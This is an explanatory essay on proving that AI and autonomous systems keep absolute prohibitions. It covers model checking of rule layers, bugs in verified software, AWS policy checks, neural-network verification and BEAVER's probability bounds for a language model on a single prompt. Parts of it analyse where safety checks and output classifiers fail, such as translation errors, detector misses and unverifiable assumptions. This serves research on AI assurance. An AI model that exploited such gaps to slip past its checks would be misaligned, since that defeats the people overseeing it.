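# Verifying that a trained AI model keeps an absolute prohibition

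## What model checking proves about a symbolic rule layer

A rule layer is separate code that sits between the part of a system that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. It blocks any proposal that breaks an explicit rule. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) presented one of the first examples in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. Their component limits an autonomous system's lethal actions to those that the Laws of War and the Rules of Engagement allow.

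*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how the governor intercepts the planning system's signals. If a signal involves lethal force, the governor gathers the available information about the situation, puts it into logical form and compares it with a list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes the action if any prohibition is broken or any obligation is unmet. Arkin and colleagues also had the governor notify the planner, so that it could plan again, and warn the operator about the constraint at issue. Their work made the large assumption that the machine could already tell a legitimate target from anything else despite the confusion of battle, and their case studies supplied that information in advance. They demonstrated the governor on chosen scenarios, which did not establish what the code would do in all the others. Later researchers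 used model checking to address this question for similar components.

### How model checking works

Model checking automatically decides whether a finite description of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field in 1981. *Model Checking*, their Turing lecture, explains that the method either confirms that the property holds or produces an execution that breaks it.

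The engineer first models the program as a set of states and transitions. A state assigns a value to everything the program's behaviour depends on, and a transition is a step from one state to another. The engineer then writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. A hard constraint, a prohibition meant to hold whatever the arguments for breaking it, usually takes the form □(condition → blocked), which means that in every state the system can reach, the layer blocks the action if the forbidden condition holds.

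The checker starts from the initial states and follows every transition. When it arrives at a state it has already examined, it backs up to the last point where something else could have happened and takes the other branch. A finite model has finitely many states, so the search must end. If no reachable state breaks the property, the search amounts to a proof about the model. If one does, the checker stops and prints the path that led there, the counterexample trace. ("Eventually" properties need slightly more work, because a system breaks one of those by circling forever without arriving, and the checker has to look for such loops.)

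### A toy rule layer

For example, a warehouse robot arm must never move while a person is in the danger zone. Its rule layer reads three predicates (yes-or-no statements about the situation): whether a person is in the zone, whether the proposed action moves the arm, and whether maintenance mode is on. A programmer writes three rules, and the layer applies the first one that fits.

1. If maintenance mode is on, allow the action.
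2. If a person is in the zone and the action moves the arm, block it.
3. Otherwise, allow the action.

The first rule is there so that technicians can test the arm. The property to check is □(person in zone ∧ action moves arm → blocked). Three predicates give 2³ = 8 states:

| Person in zone | Action moves arm | Maintenance mode | Rule applied | Decision | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3 | allow | kept |
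| no | no | yes | 1 | allow | kept |
| no | yes | no | 3 | allow | kept |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | allow | kept |
| yes | no | no | 3 | allow | kept |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | allow | kept |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | block | kept |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | allow | **broken** |

The programmer did not account for a technician standing next to the arm. Suppose all three predicates start false and change one at a time. The checker might then print this trace: someone switches maintenance mode on; a person enters the zone; the planner proposes a movement; rule 1 allows it. Swapping the first two rules fixes the error. On a second run, the rules block the movement in both states where a person is in the zone and the planner proposes a movement. The other six states don't meet that condition, so the property holds in all eight.

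A tester who tried the first version only with maintenance mode off could have run it for years without seeing a fault. But a layer that blocked every action would also pass this check, so engineers usually check a second property to make sure the layer is useful, for instance that it always allows a movement when the zone is empty.

### The robot, the human and the hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a robot that had to choose between harms. Winfield's group in Bristol had earlier built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to a robot, predicts the outcome for everyone present and keeps only the least harmful actions. In the scenario, a person walks towards a hole in the ground. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may step into the person's way because a collision does less harm than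 a fall. The example scoring gives a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10.

The Bristol group tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for humans. The robot diverted a single "human" from danger every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and her co-authors had to rebuild the system to get a proof. Their checker, AJPF, runs programs on a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and try alternatives. It needs a finite number of states, which a physical arena does not have, so they put a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could go to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

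AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell, because in several situations the hole lay between the robot and the human, so a straight rescue path would have taken the robot into the hole first. Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property for each of the two humans. If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that a safe path to that human exists, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. "Belief" here means an entry in the program's store of facts. They also exported the model to PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities, and found that the first human never fell while the second fell 71.9% of the time. The two results are consistent because the theorem applies only when the robot has a safe path to the human. Whenever both humans moved towards the hole at the same time, the hole lay between the robot and the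 second human, so the robot had no such path.

The most general result came from checking the consequence engine alone, outside the grid. The engine had four abstract actions to choose from, and for each one the test environment could report any mixture of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. AJPF explored every combination. Sixteen independent yes-or-no outcomes make 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, though the paper gives no state count or run time. The check proved that if the engine selects an action under which it predicts the human will fall, it predicts that the human will fall under each of the other three. A companion theorem shows that the engine selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if, under every alternative, it predicts that the human will fall, the robot will fall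 or the human will collide with something.

The theorem is about the simulation's predictions, so it remains true even if the simulation wrongly forecasts a safe outcome and the person falls in. It also applies to a Java rewrite of the engine, which ranked outcomes by strict priority, whereas the program on the Bristol robots combined its scores in a weighted sum. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later noted the gap between the probabilities from the grid and the results of the physical experiments. They concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of an ethics module from the larger program around it.

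### An aircraft with no good options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues describe ETHAN, a prototype agent they designed for unmanned aircraft. It also chooses the least bad course. In normal flight it follows ordinary plans, which its designers assume are lawful and ethical. When those plans run out or fail, it requests new ones from an external planner. Each new plan comes with labels for the ethical concerns it may violate, and each concern has a rank. The agent compares the plans by their gravest violations first, then by the number of violations at each rank.

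One scenario begins with a fuel warning and no safe landing site. The planner offers a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. The agent chooses the road. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines risks damaging critical infrastructure, but the field also adds a risk of hitting objects on the ground. Landing in the field with people would violate the most serious concern.

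The proof concerned a different scenario, in which an intruding aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and let each of the agent's plans succeed or fail, so it covered every order in which the agent might try them. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern in the scenario. Together, these mean that if the chosen plan violates some concern, then each untried alternative violates a concern at least as grave. For each property, the checker explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds. Dennis and Fisher give a similar summary of the main result for the fuller version of ETHAN that the group published in 2016, saying that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only because all the other available options are worse.

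A small discrepancy in the prototype paper shows why such a property is useful. In the text on a brake failure before take-off, a collision with a manned aircraft has the highest rank, 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft has the lowest, 1. The printed program listing reverses these ranks. Under the paper's ordering rule, an agent running that listing would roll straight into the manned aircraft instead of turning off the runway. This is probably a misprint, since the agent turns left in the text, and the proofs concerned the intruder scenario, not this one. But checking the same kind of property on the brake scenario would catch the error, because the property is stated in terms of the concerns themselves, not the ranks the program gives them. A checker can expose a mistake in a rule only if someone has stated the requirement independently of that rule.

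Neither ETHAN nor the consequence engine enforces a hard constraint. Dennis and colleagues call their ethical concerns "soft constraints", which the agent may violate when no better plan is available. An absolute prohibition is easier to check because it requires no comparison between plans, but some permitted action must always exist. An aircraft short of fuel has to come down somewhere, and a veto on every available plan would leave it with no permitted way to do so. A system that answers questions can always decline, so the only loss from a veto is a useful answer.

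### State explosion

Each extra predicate doubles the number of possible states. The toy arm had three predicates and eight states; twenty predicates give about a million states, and forty give about 1.1 trillion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking.

Bremner and colleagues checked the ethics module of a small humanoid robot. The robot compares possible tasks first by how close each would bring a human to danger, then by how well it obeys an instruction, then by the danger to the robot itself. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a simple illustration and did not propose them as a serious code. A tool translated the module from its Python code automatically, which tied the checked model more closely to the program on the robot. During the check, the environment supplied every possible result of the comparisons between tasks.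 With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and checking the three properties took 43, 48 and 52 seconds.

With three tasks, the researchers stopped the run after a week. The model checker quickly found a counterexample to another property, that the module eventually selects some task. The test environment could supply inconsistent comparisons, for instance that task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1. Given such a cycle, the module selects nothing.

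Bremner and colleagues then added assumptions that rule out such inconsistent comparisons. All the properties were then verified, including the one that had failed. The model had 1,708,076 states, and the three properties that represent Asimov's laws took between 64 and 76 hours each. A third task had multiplied the state count by more than 1,400, even with assumptions that shrink the search. The verification result holds only under the assumptions. Bremner and colleagues say nothing guarantees that such assumptions are correct, though they give informal arguments for these ones. They also point to a method that derives a monitor from the assumptions, so that the deployed system can detect when they no longer hold and it has entered an unverified condition.

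The field can improve on these times, since the group ran everything on a desktop computer with a checker they describe as poor at large searches. Clarke, in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, accepts that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but reports that better data structures and search algorithms have made it possible to check systems with astronomical numbers of states. Work on ethical rules is still at the prototype stage. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, built models from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and tested whether checking them was computationally feasible.

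A rule layer is easier to check if its designer keeps it small and separate. If the layer only vetoes proposals and stores nothing between them, there is little more to check than the combinations of its predicates. Adding planning, comparison and a history soon produces too many states to check.

### What the proof covers

Each of these results shows that the program's choice satisfies the property for every combination of beliefs and predictions that the modelled environment can supply. Bremner and colleagues describe model checking as a kind of exhaustive testing, which distinguishes it from testing a sample. Suppose that a rule layer reads twenty predicates and fails on exactly one combination of their values. A tester who draws a million combinations at random has about a 39% chance of missing the bad one, so a million clean trials cannot rule it out. More sampling would lower that chance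 but would not establish anything about the untested combinations. A checker that completes its search is certain to find the fault.

A proof over all inputs also holds regardless of how often a case comes up. The proof for the repaired robot arm covers both a technician who enters the zone once in ten years and a saboteur who arranges the worst combination on purpose, provided that the saboteur can act only through the inputs in the model. A failure rate measured on ordinary use, by contrast, can become meaningless once someone starts searching for the exception.

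The proviso matters because the proof covers only the program's choice given its inputs. Bremner and colleagues concede that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, and they claim only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the arm's camera misses the technician, the layer allows the movement and the theorem still holds. Such errors in the predicates have caused real failures. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the environment engineers model at design time and the one the system later works in. He regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge to verification. He recommends symbolic components for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems because they are easier to inspect than neural networks and much easier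 to verify.

Someone also has to write down the property to be checked. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reviewed existing standards for robots, vehicles and medical equipment and concluded that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. Ethical requirements are even harder to specify. After more than a decade of such proofs, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, still treat it as an open question which properties a machine-ethics system should have, and doubt that asking the people affected for their values is enough to guarantee a correct system.

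An absolute prohibition avoids part of this difficulty because nobody needs to rank it against anything else. "Never help to build a biological weapon" has the same form as the robot arm rule: □(the response helps to build a biological weapon → blocked). A model checker could quickly prove that a layer containing only this rule obeys it. But nearly all of the problem is deciding whether the rule's one predicate is true of a given page of chemistry or biology, and no one has written a symbolic rule that can do this.

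## Where verified rule systems have still failed

Ethical rule layers are still prototypes, so there is little record of how they fail in use. But researchers have searched for bugs in other software that its developers had proved correct. Nearly all the bugs they found were outside the part the proof covered.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol that should keep the copies consistent even if a server crashes or the network loses or repeats messages. Programmers often get such protocols wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written proofs about the code itself and used a program to check every step of those proofs. Unlike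 model checking, this method does not require the system to have a finite number of states.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran it while a tool disturbed the network and the disk. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (the statement of what the system must do) | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that passed any program |
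| Shim layer (code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system) | 11 | A server that ran one command as several |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. A more worrying bug, in Verdi, let a client send a single command that the server carried out as two or more. The shim code used line breaks to separate commands but did not mark the line breaks that a client put inside a command. A rule layer would have the same weakness if it checked each command as a unit and the program behind it split commands differently.

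Another Verdi bug made a server run out of memory and crash when a second server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came directly from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use, so the code could satisfy the theorem and still crash.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool undermined the proof itself. The tool ran the verifier and checked its output for errors. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the verifier printed a normal-looking summary followed by a crash message, but the tool stopped reading after the summary. It then reported success and built the program, even if the program asserted something false. IronFleet's package included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

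The specification bugs did not harm the running servers, but they would have let faulty servers pass verification. IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. Fonseca's group changed seven lines to remove the protection against duplicates, and the altered server still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard exactly-once execution as part of the property they had set out to prove. Customers therefore could not rely on the proof to rule out duplicate execution.

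The search also produced evidence in favour of proof. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in any of the three protocols, although they looked specifically for one. They then sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and were searched differently. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected that the right comparison is with software checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study does not resolve that objection, but it shows that the proofs worked where they applied, in a part of the software where mature projects still make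 mistakes.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

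Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two compilers they tested most. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

Yang and colleagues also found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. In one of them, the compiled program treated −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large, and in this case it did. Yang and colleagues found a handful of crashes as well.

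Csmith found no bugs in the optimising part of CompCert, which the proof did cover, but it found bugs in that part of all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no bugs that produced wrong code, after Yang's group had used about six years of processor time to look for them.

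Csmith's designers built it to find bugs in exactly this part of a compiler, so the clean result carries some weight. But Csmith's programs contained no strings or floating-point numbers, among other things. A compiler can also get a clean result on one generator's programs without a proof. In 2019 John Regehr, who helped create Csmith, reported that LLVM had passed a million Csmith tests overnight without a crash or wrong code. Unlike such tests, the proof also covers programs that no generator has produced.

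### Errors in the predicates

In a rule layer, the sensors and classifiers that set the predicates occupy the place of the unverified front end. Consider the rule "never act if a civilian is present". Suppose that the rule's code is perfect and that the detector misses a civilian in 1 case in 1,000. Like the robot arm's layer when its camera misses the technician, the rule then allows the action. So

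P(action allowed | civilian present) = P(detector misses | civilian present) = 1/1,000.

If the system proposes an action in 10,000 situations with a civilian present, it will go ahead in about ten of them. Including situations without civilians makes the risk look smaller. If civilians are present in one situation out of fifty, the system wrongly acts in only 1 in 50,000 situations overall, but the risk when a civilian is present is still about 1 in 1,000.

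Rules with several conditions can fail more often than rules with one. Suppose a rule blocks an action only if ten predicates are all true, and the detector for each predicate independently misses 1 case in 1,000. The chance that at least one detector misses, letting the forbidden action through, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

A designer can reduce the chance of missing a civilian by adding a second detector and a rule that blocks the action if either one detects a civilian. If the two detectors fail independently, both miss in only one case in a million. But if half of each detector's misses happen in smoke that blinds both, they miss together in about 1 case in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The designer can also make a detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms.

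All of this assumes that "civilian" has a definition that a detector could apply. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the discrete statements that symbolic reasoning needs. A designer who implements an abstract term must choose one restricted reading of it. Even for "in the danger zone", the designer must decide whether an outstretched hand counts. A detector can match its designer's definition every time and still let through cases that the people who wrote the rule meant to forbid.

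Researchers working on ethical rule layers have mostly avoided these problems. Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies they reviewed either supplied the evidence ready-made, as Arkin's did, or gathered it by very simple methods. They called this part of the field particularly under-explored.

### A governor that learns its predicate

A recent design fills the gap with a language model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a component that decides whether a robot arm may carry out a task. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. It works in three steps:

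1. DistilBERT, a small language model, reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability that the action is unsafe. The researchers trained it for this on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
2. A formula turns the estimate into a risk score: 0.6 × the probability of "unsafe", plus 0.2 × the model's uncertainty, plus 0.2 × the variance of its two probabilities. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the larger of the two.
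3. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The first step is learned, and the researchers chose the weights in the second by experiment. Only the third resembles a rule layer. The classifier has only two classes, safe and unsafe, so the probability of "unsafe" also determines the uncertainty and the variance. With these weights, the score rises whenever that probability rises. The governor is therefore equivalent to a single cut-off on the classifier's output.

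A model checker could immediately prove that the arm never performs a task whose score is at or above the threshold. The paper lists "formal compliance conditions" among its contributions but contains no theorem or proof. Even a proof about the threshold would provide little assurance of safety, because the classifier missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, or about 33%. That miss rate is more than 300 times that of the imaginary civilian detector. The classifier also raised false alarms on 324 of 1,497 acceptable actions, or about 22%. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

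By one standard measure, its performance on new examples worsened during training while its performance on the training examples kept improving. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge that this limits how well it generalises. They tested the governor only in simulation. It also evaluates the description of a task and not the scene, so it would not detect a person who walked up to the arm after the task had begun. They intend it to supplement ordinary safety controls that do sense the surroundings.

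### Translating language into logic

Checking rules about what a system may say requires a translator instead of a sensor. The largest commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that checks whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a customer's written policy.

The customer first uploads the policy. In AWS's example, an airline requires passengers to email any correction to the spelling of a name within 24 hours of buying the ticket. The service breaks the document into units, translates them into formal logic and combines them into a set of rules and variables, which the customer can review and edit. When the chatbot answers a passenger, a language model translates the conversation into values for those variables. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

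The solver's part is exact, but the translation can go wrong. If a passenger says "I wrote to you that evening", the model has to determine whether this means an email and how many hours had passed. If it gets either value wrong, the proof is valid but doesn't describe the passenger's actual case. AWS's documentation for the service, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, states that accuracy depends on how well the language model translates, and that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may count as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service returns a finding but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own program has to act on it.

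Amazon's claims for the service mix proof with measurement. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance". "Up to" means the figure is a best case, not a guaranteed minimum. AWS gave the same figure the following summer in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

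*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the technical account of the service, reports soundness of more than 99% and a false positive rate near zero. In logic, a sound procedure never approves a statement that does not follow. The 99% figure is instead a success rate on a particular set of test cases, which the service's developers measured on their own benchmarks. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for questions about airline tickets. For a prohibition meant to hold without exception, it would be ten times the miss rate of the civilian detector, if the errors were forbidden responses that the checker let through.

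To catch mistakes, the service translates each text several times and checks that the results are logically equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried a related test on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A language model translates a sentence into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A formal tool compares the two logical versions. If they differ, at least one translation step has gone wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model may misread a sentence the same way each time.

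Some sentences have no single correct translation into logic. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that an infusion pump's alarm sound if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. The limit could apply to the current dose or to everything the pump has delivered, and a language model may choose one reading without saying so. The paper's system, VERIMED, therefore screens each requirement for ambiguity before it produces any logic.

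*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for symbolic checkers in AI reasoning, holds that a solver's certification remains sound when a language model translates its input. The model may propose and translate, but a sound program still checks every step it accepts. On this view, soundness becomes a matter of probability only if a learned model also delivers the verdict. This is convincing for mathematics when people have already written the theorem in formal language and the model only has to find a proof. It is less convincing for a policy check, where the language model also writes the statement that the solver certifies, and no solver can check whether that statement matches what the passenger wrote.

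### Testing the assumptions

Defenders of formal methods can accept all of these failures and still argue that the proofs were worth having. A proof confines failure to the assumptions it rests on, and engineers can test each assumption separately. A single bug in the code can make ordinary software fail, but Fonseca and colleagues argue that a verified component can break a proved property only if the code contains a bug and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides it.

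The faulty specifications, shim layers and tools typically amounted to only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for only these parts, not the verified code, and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they built the tests from bugs they had already found, so the tests might catch a smaller share in another system.

The same approach can be applied to rule layers. Dennis and Fisher propose a design in which separate modules gather the evidence for each ethical concern and a central component reasons about it. Engineers can then verify the reasoning once and measure each module's accuracy separately. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) describe a similar system for AI agents, which turns a written policy into many narrow yes-or-no questions for small language models and combines the answers with ordinary code. During development, the system also generates cases designed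 to make the program depart from the policy. Mazza and Levi report that it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that every decision is correct, but a developer who finds a wrong one can trace it to a particular question.

The argument has two weak points. First, engineers don't start with a complete list of assumptions. Verdi's developers unintentionally assumed that memory would never run out, and this came to light only when a server crashed. Second, some assumptions are much harder to test than others. For the robot arm, engineers might assume that a sensor detects anyone in the zone and that its signal reaches the layer before the arm moves. They can test both with a stopwatch and a few volunteers. For "never help to build a biological weapon", the main assumption is that a classifier recognises every response that gives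 such help, in any language or disguise. The classifier is itself a trained model, so testing it is nearly as hard as testing the model whose responses it checks.

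## What can be proved about a trained model

A developer can also build a hard constraint into the model itself by training it to refuse. Such a trained constraint has no separate code for a model checker to examine, so any proof has to be about the neural network that generates the text.

### Why "never" is literally false

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token t in its vocabulary a score z(t) and converts the scores into probabilities. A program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling at temperature 1. Two lines show that a model sampled in this way can produce any text at all:

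P(next token is t) = e^z(t) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all tokens) > 0

P(whole text) = the product of the probabilities of its tokens > 0

An exponential is always positive, and so is a product of positive numbers. This applies to instructions for making a weapon as much as to a poem. For any prompt, then, the claim that the model can never violate the constraint is false. (A computer may round the tiniest probabilities down to zero, but this is an accident of its arithmetic and owes nothing to the training.)

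Other ways of choosing tokens change the argument. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has one response. If the computation is repeatable, a single run shows whether the model violates the constraint on that prompt. Truncated decoding keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, such as the top 50, and gives the rest a probability of zero. The model then cannot produce a violating text if any of its tokens falls outside the list. But a violation can be worded in many ways, and truncation guarantees compliance on a prompt only if it rules out all of them. Anyone who runs a model from its published weights can also switch truncation off.

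How much a positive probability of violation matters depends on its size. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 could write a recipe for a weapon, but it would produce any particular text of 100 tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Suppose that a model gives a billion responses a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of violating the constraint, the model violates it about 1,000 times a day. If the chance is 10⁻³⁰, the probability of even one violation in a century is less than one in a quadrillion.

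A useful proof would therefore put an upper limit on the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt produces a violating response, for every prompt someone might send.

### Proofs about small networks

Researchers can already prove that some neural networks satisfy a property for every input in a given range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories.

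A typical property is that the network never chooses a certain advisory for any input within certain ranges. The inputs vary continuously, so a checker can't test them one by one, as a model checker does with states. Instead, it writes the network as a set of equations and uses a solver to look for an input that breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds throughout those ranges.

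Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each case alone is a simple linear equation. But which case applies to each neuron depends on the input, so for 300 neurons a solver may have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* delays splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as it can. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this and other improvements let it verify networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

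Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. For one benchmark in the latest verification competition, the designer translated logic puzzles into small networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that worked quickly on every network would also solve all such puzzles quickly. As with state explosion, the result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier.

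Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the tools have come. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples for the other 1,182. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer against it and 94 against the tool in fourth place, so these verifiers can have bugs too. The networks were small by the standards of language models:

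| Network | Parameters | What a typical proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Variants of one sentence, represented as a range of numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels of one image |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image |

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with published weights, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest of these and nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers, which are the closest to it in design. The number of layers in those transformers was reduced for the benchmark because transformers are so hard to verify.

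The sentence classifier is the closest of these to the problem of a trained constraint. One of its two versions sorts questions people ask medical chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network then classifies the list. The proof covers every list within a certain range, but not the language model that produced them. If a new wording of the same question produces a list outside that range, the proof doesn't apply to it.

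*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that solvers and the main alternative, abstract interpretation, so far work only for small networks. Abstract interpretation passes a range of inputs through the network at once and computes a range certain to contain all the outputs. According to the paper, progress in this method should make it feasible to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

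Faster tools would still need a precise property to prove. For ACAS Xu, that property is a condition on five output numbers, but no one has yet written a precise property for the ban on helping to build a biological weapon.

### Too many prompts to check

A rule layer reads only a few predicates, but a language model reads the whole prompt, and any token may affect the response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

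100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

Most of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts are gibberish. But even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, which is far too many to check one at a time, and many real prompts are much longer. Testing a random sample gives only a statistical limit on the average rate of violations. Some researchers propose avoiding the problem by building AI systems with proved guarantees from the start.

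### How BEAVER bounds one prompt

Proofs about a single prompt are feasible, even for large models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that produces them.

BEAVER takes a model, a prompt and a judge. The judge is a program that reads a finished response and decides whether it violates the constraint. BEAVER then computes two sound bounds on the probability that the response complies, meaning that the true value provably lies between them. It stores the possible responses in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token and each node records the probability that the model's response begins with the text up to that point. The tips of the tree make up the frontier. Each tip is either a finished response that the judge has approved, a finished response that it has rejected, or unresolved text. At the start, the frontier contains only the empty text,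 which is unresolved and has probability 1. BEAVER then repeats these steps:

1. It selects the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If the text is a finished response, the judge approves or rejects it.
3. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It replaces the text with its continuations, which share out its probability between them.
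4. It stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model asked for a command that lists all the files in a folder. The judge rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or touches the password file. The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm", which deletes files, 0.12, with the remaining 0.13 spread over three others. BEAVER expands "ls" first, splitting its 0.60 into 0.36 for "ls -la", 0.18 for "ls" as a finished response and 0.06 for "ls -R". With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model. By then the judge has approved responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected one with a probability of 0.09, leaving 0.33 unresolved. The probability of a violation is therefore between 0.09,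 if none of the unresolved text is bad, and 0.42, if all of it is.

In general,

rejected probability ≤ P(violation) ≤ rejected probability + unresolved probability.

Suppose BEAVER has proved 0.900 of the probability compliant and 0.002 violating, which leaves 0.098 unresolved. The probability of a violation then lies between 0.002 and 0.100, and nearly all of the upper bound comes from text not yet judged. BEAVER's bounds are true whenever it stops, but proving that violations are rarer than one in a million would require judging more than 99.9999% of the probability compliant.

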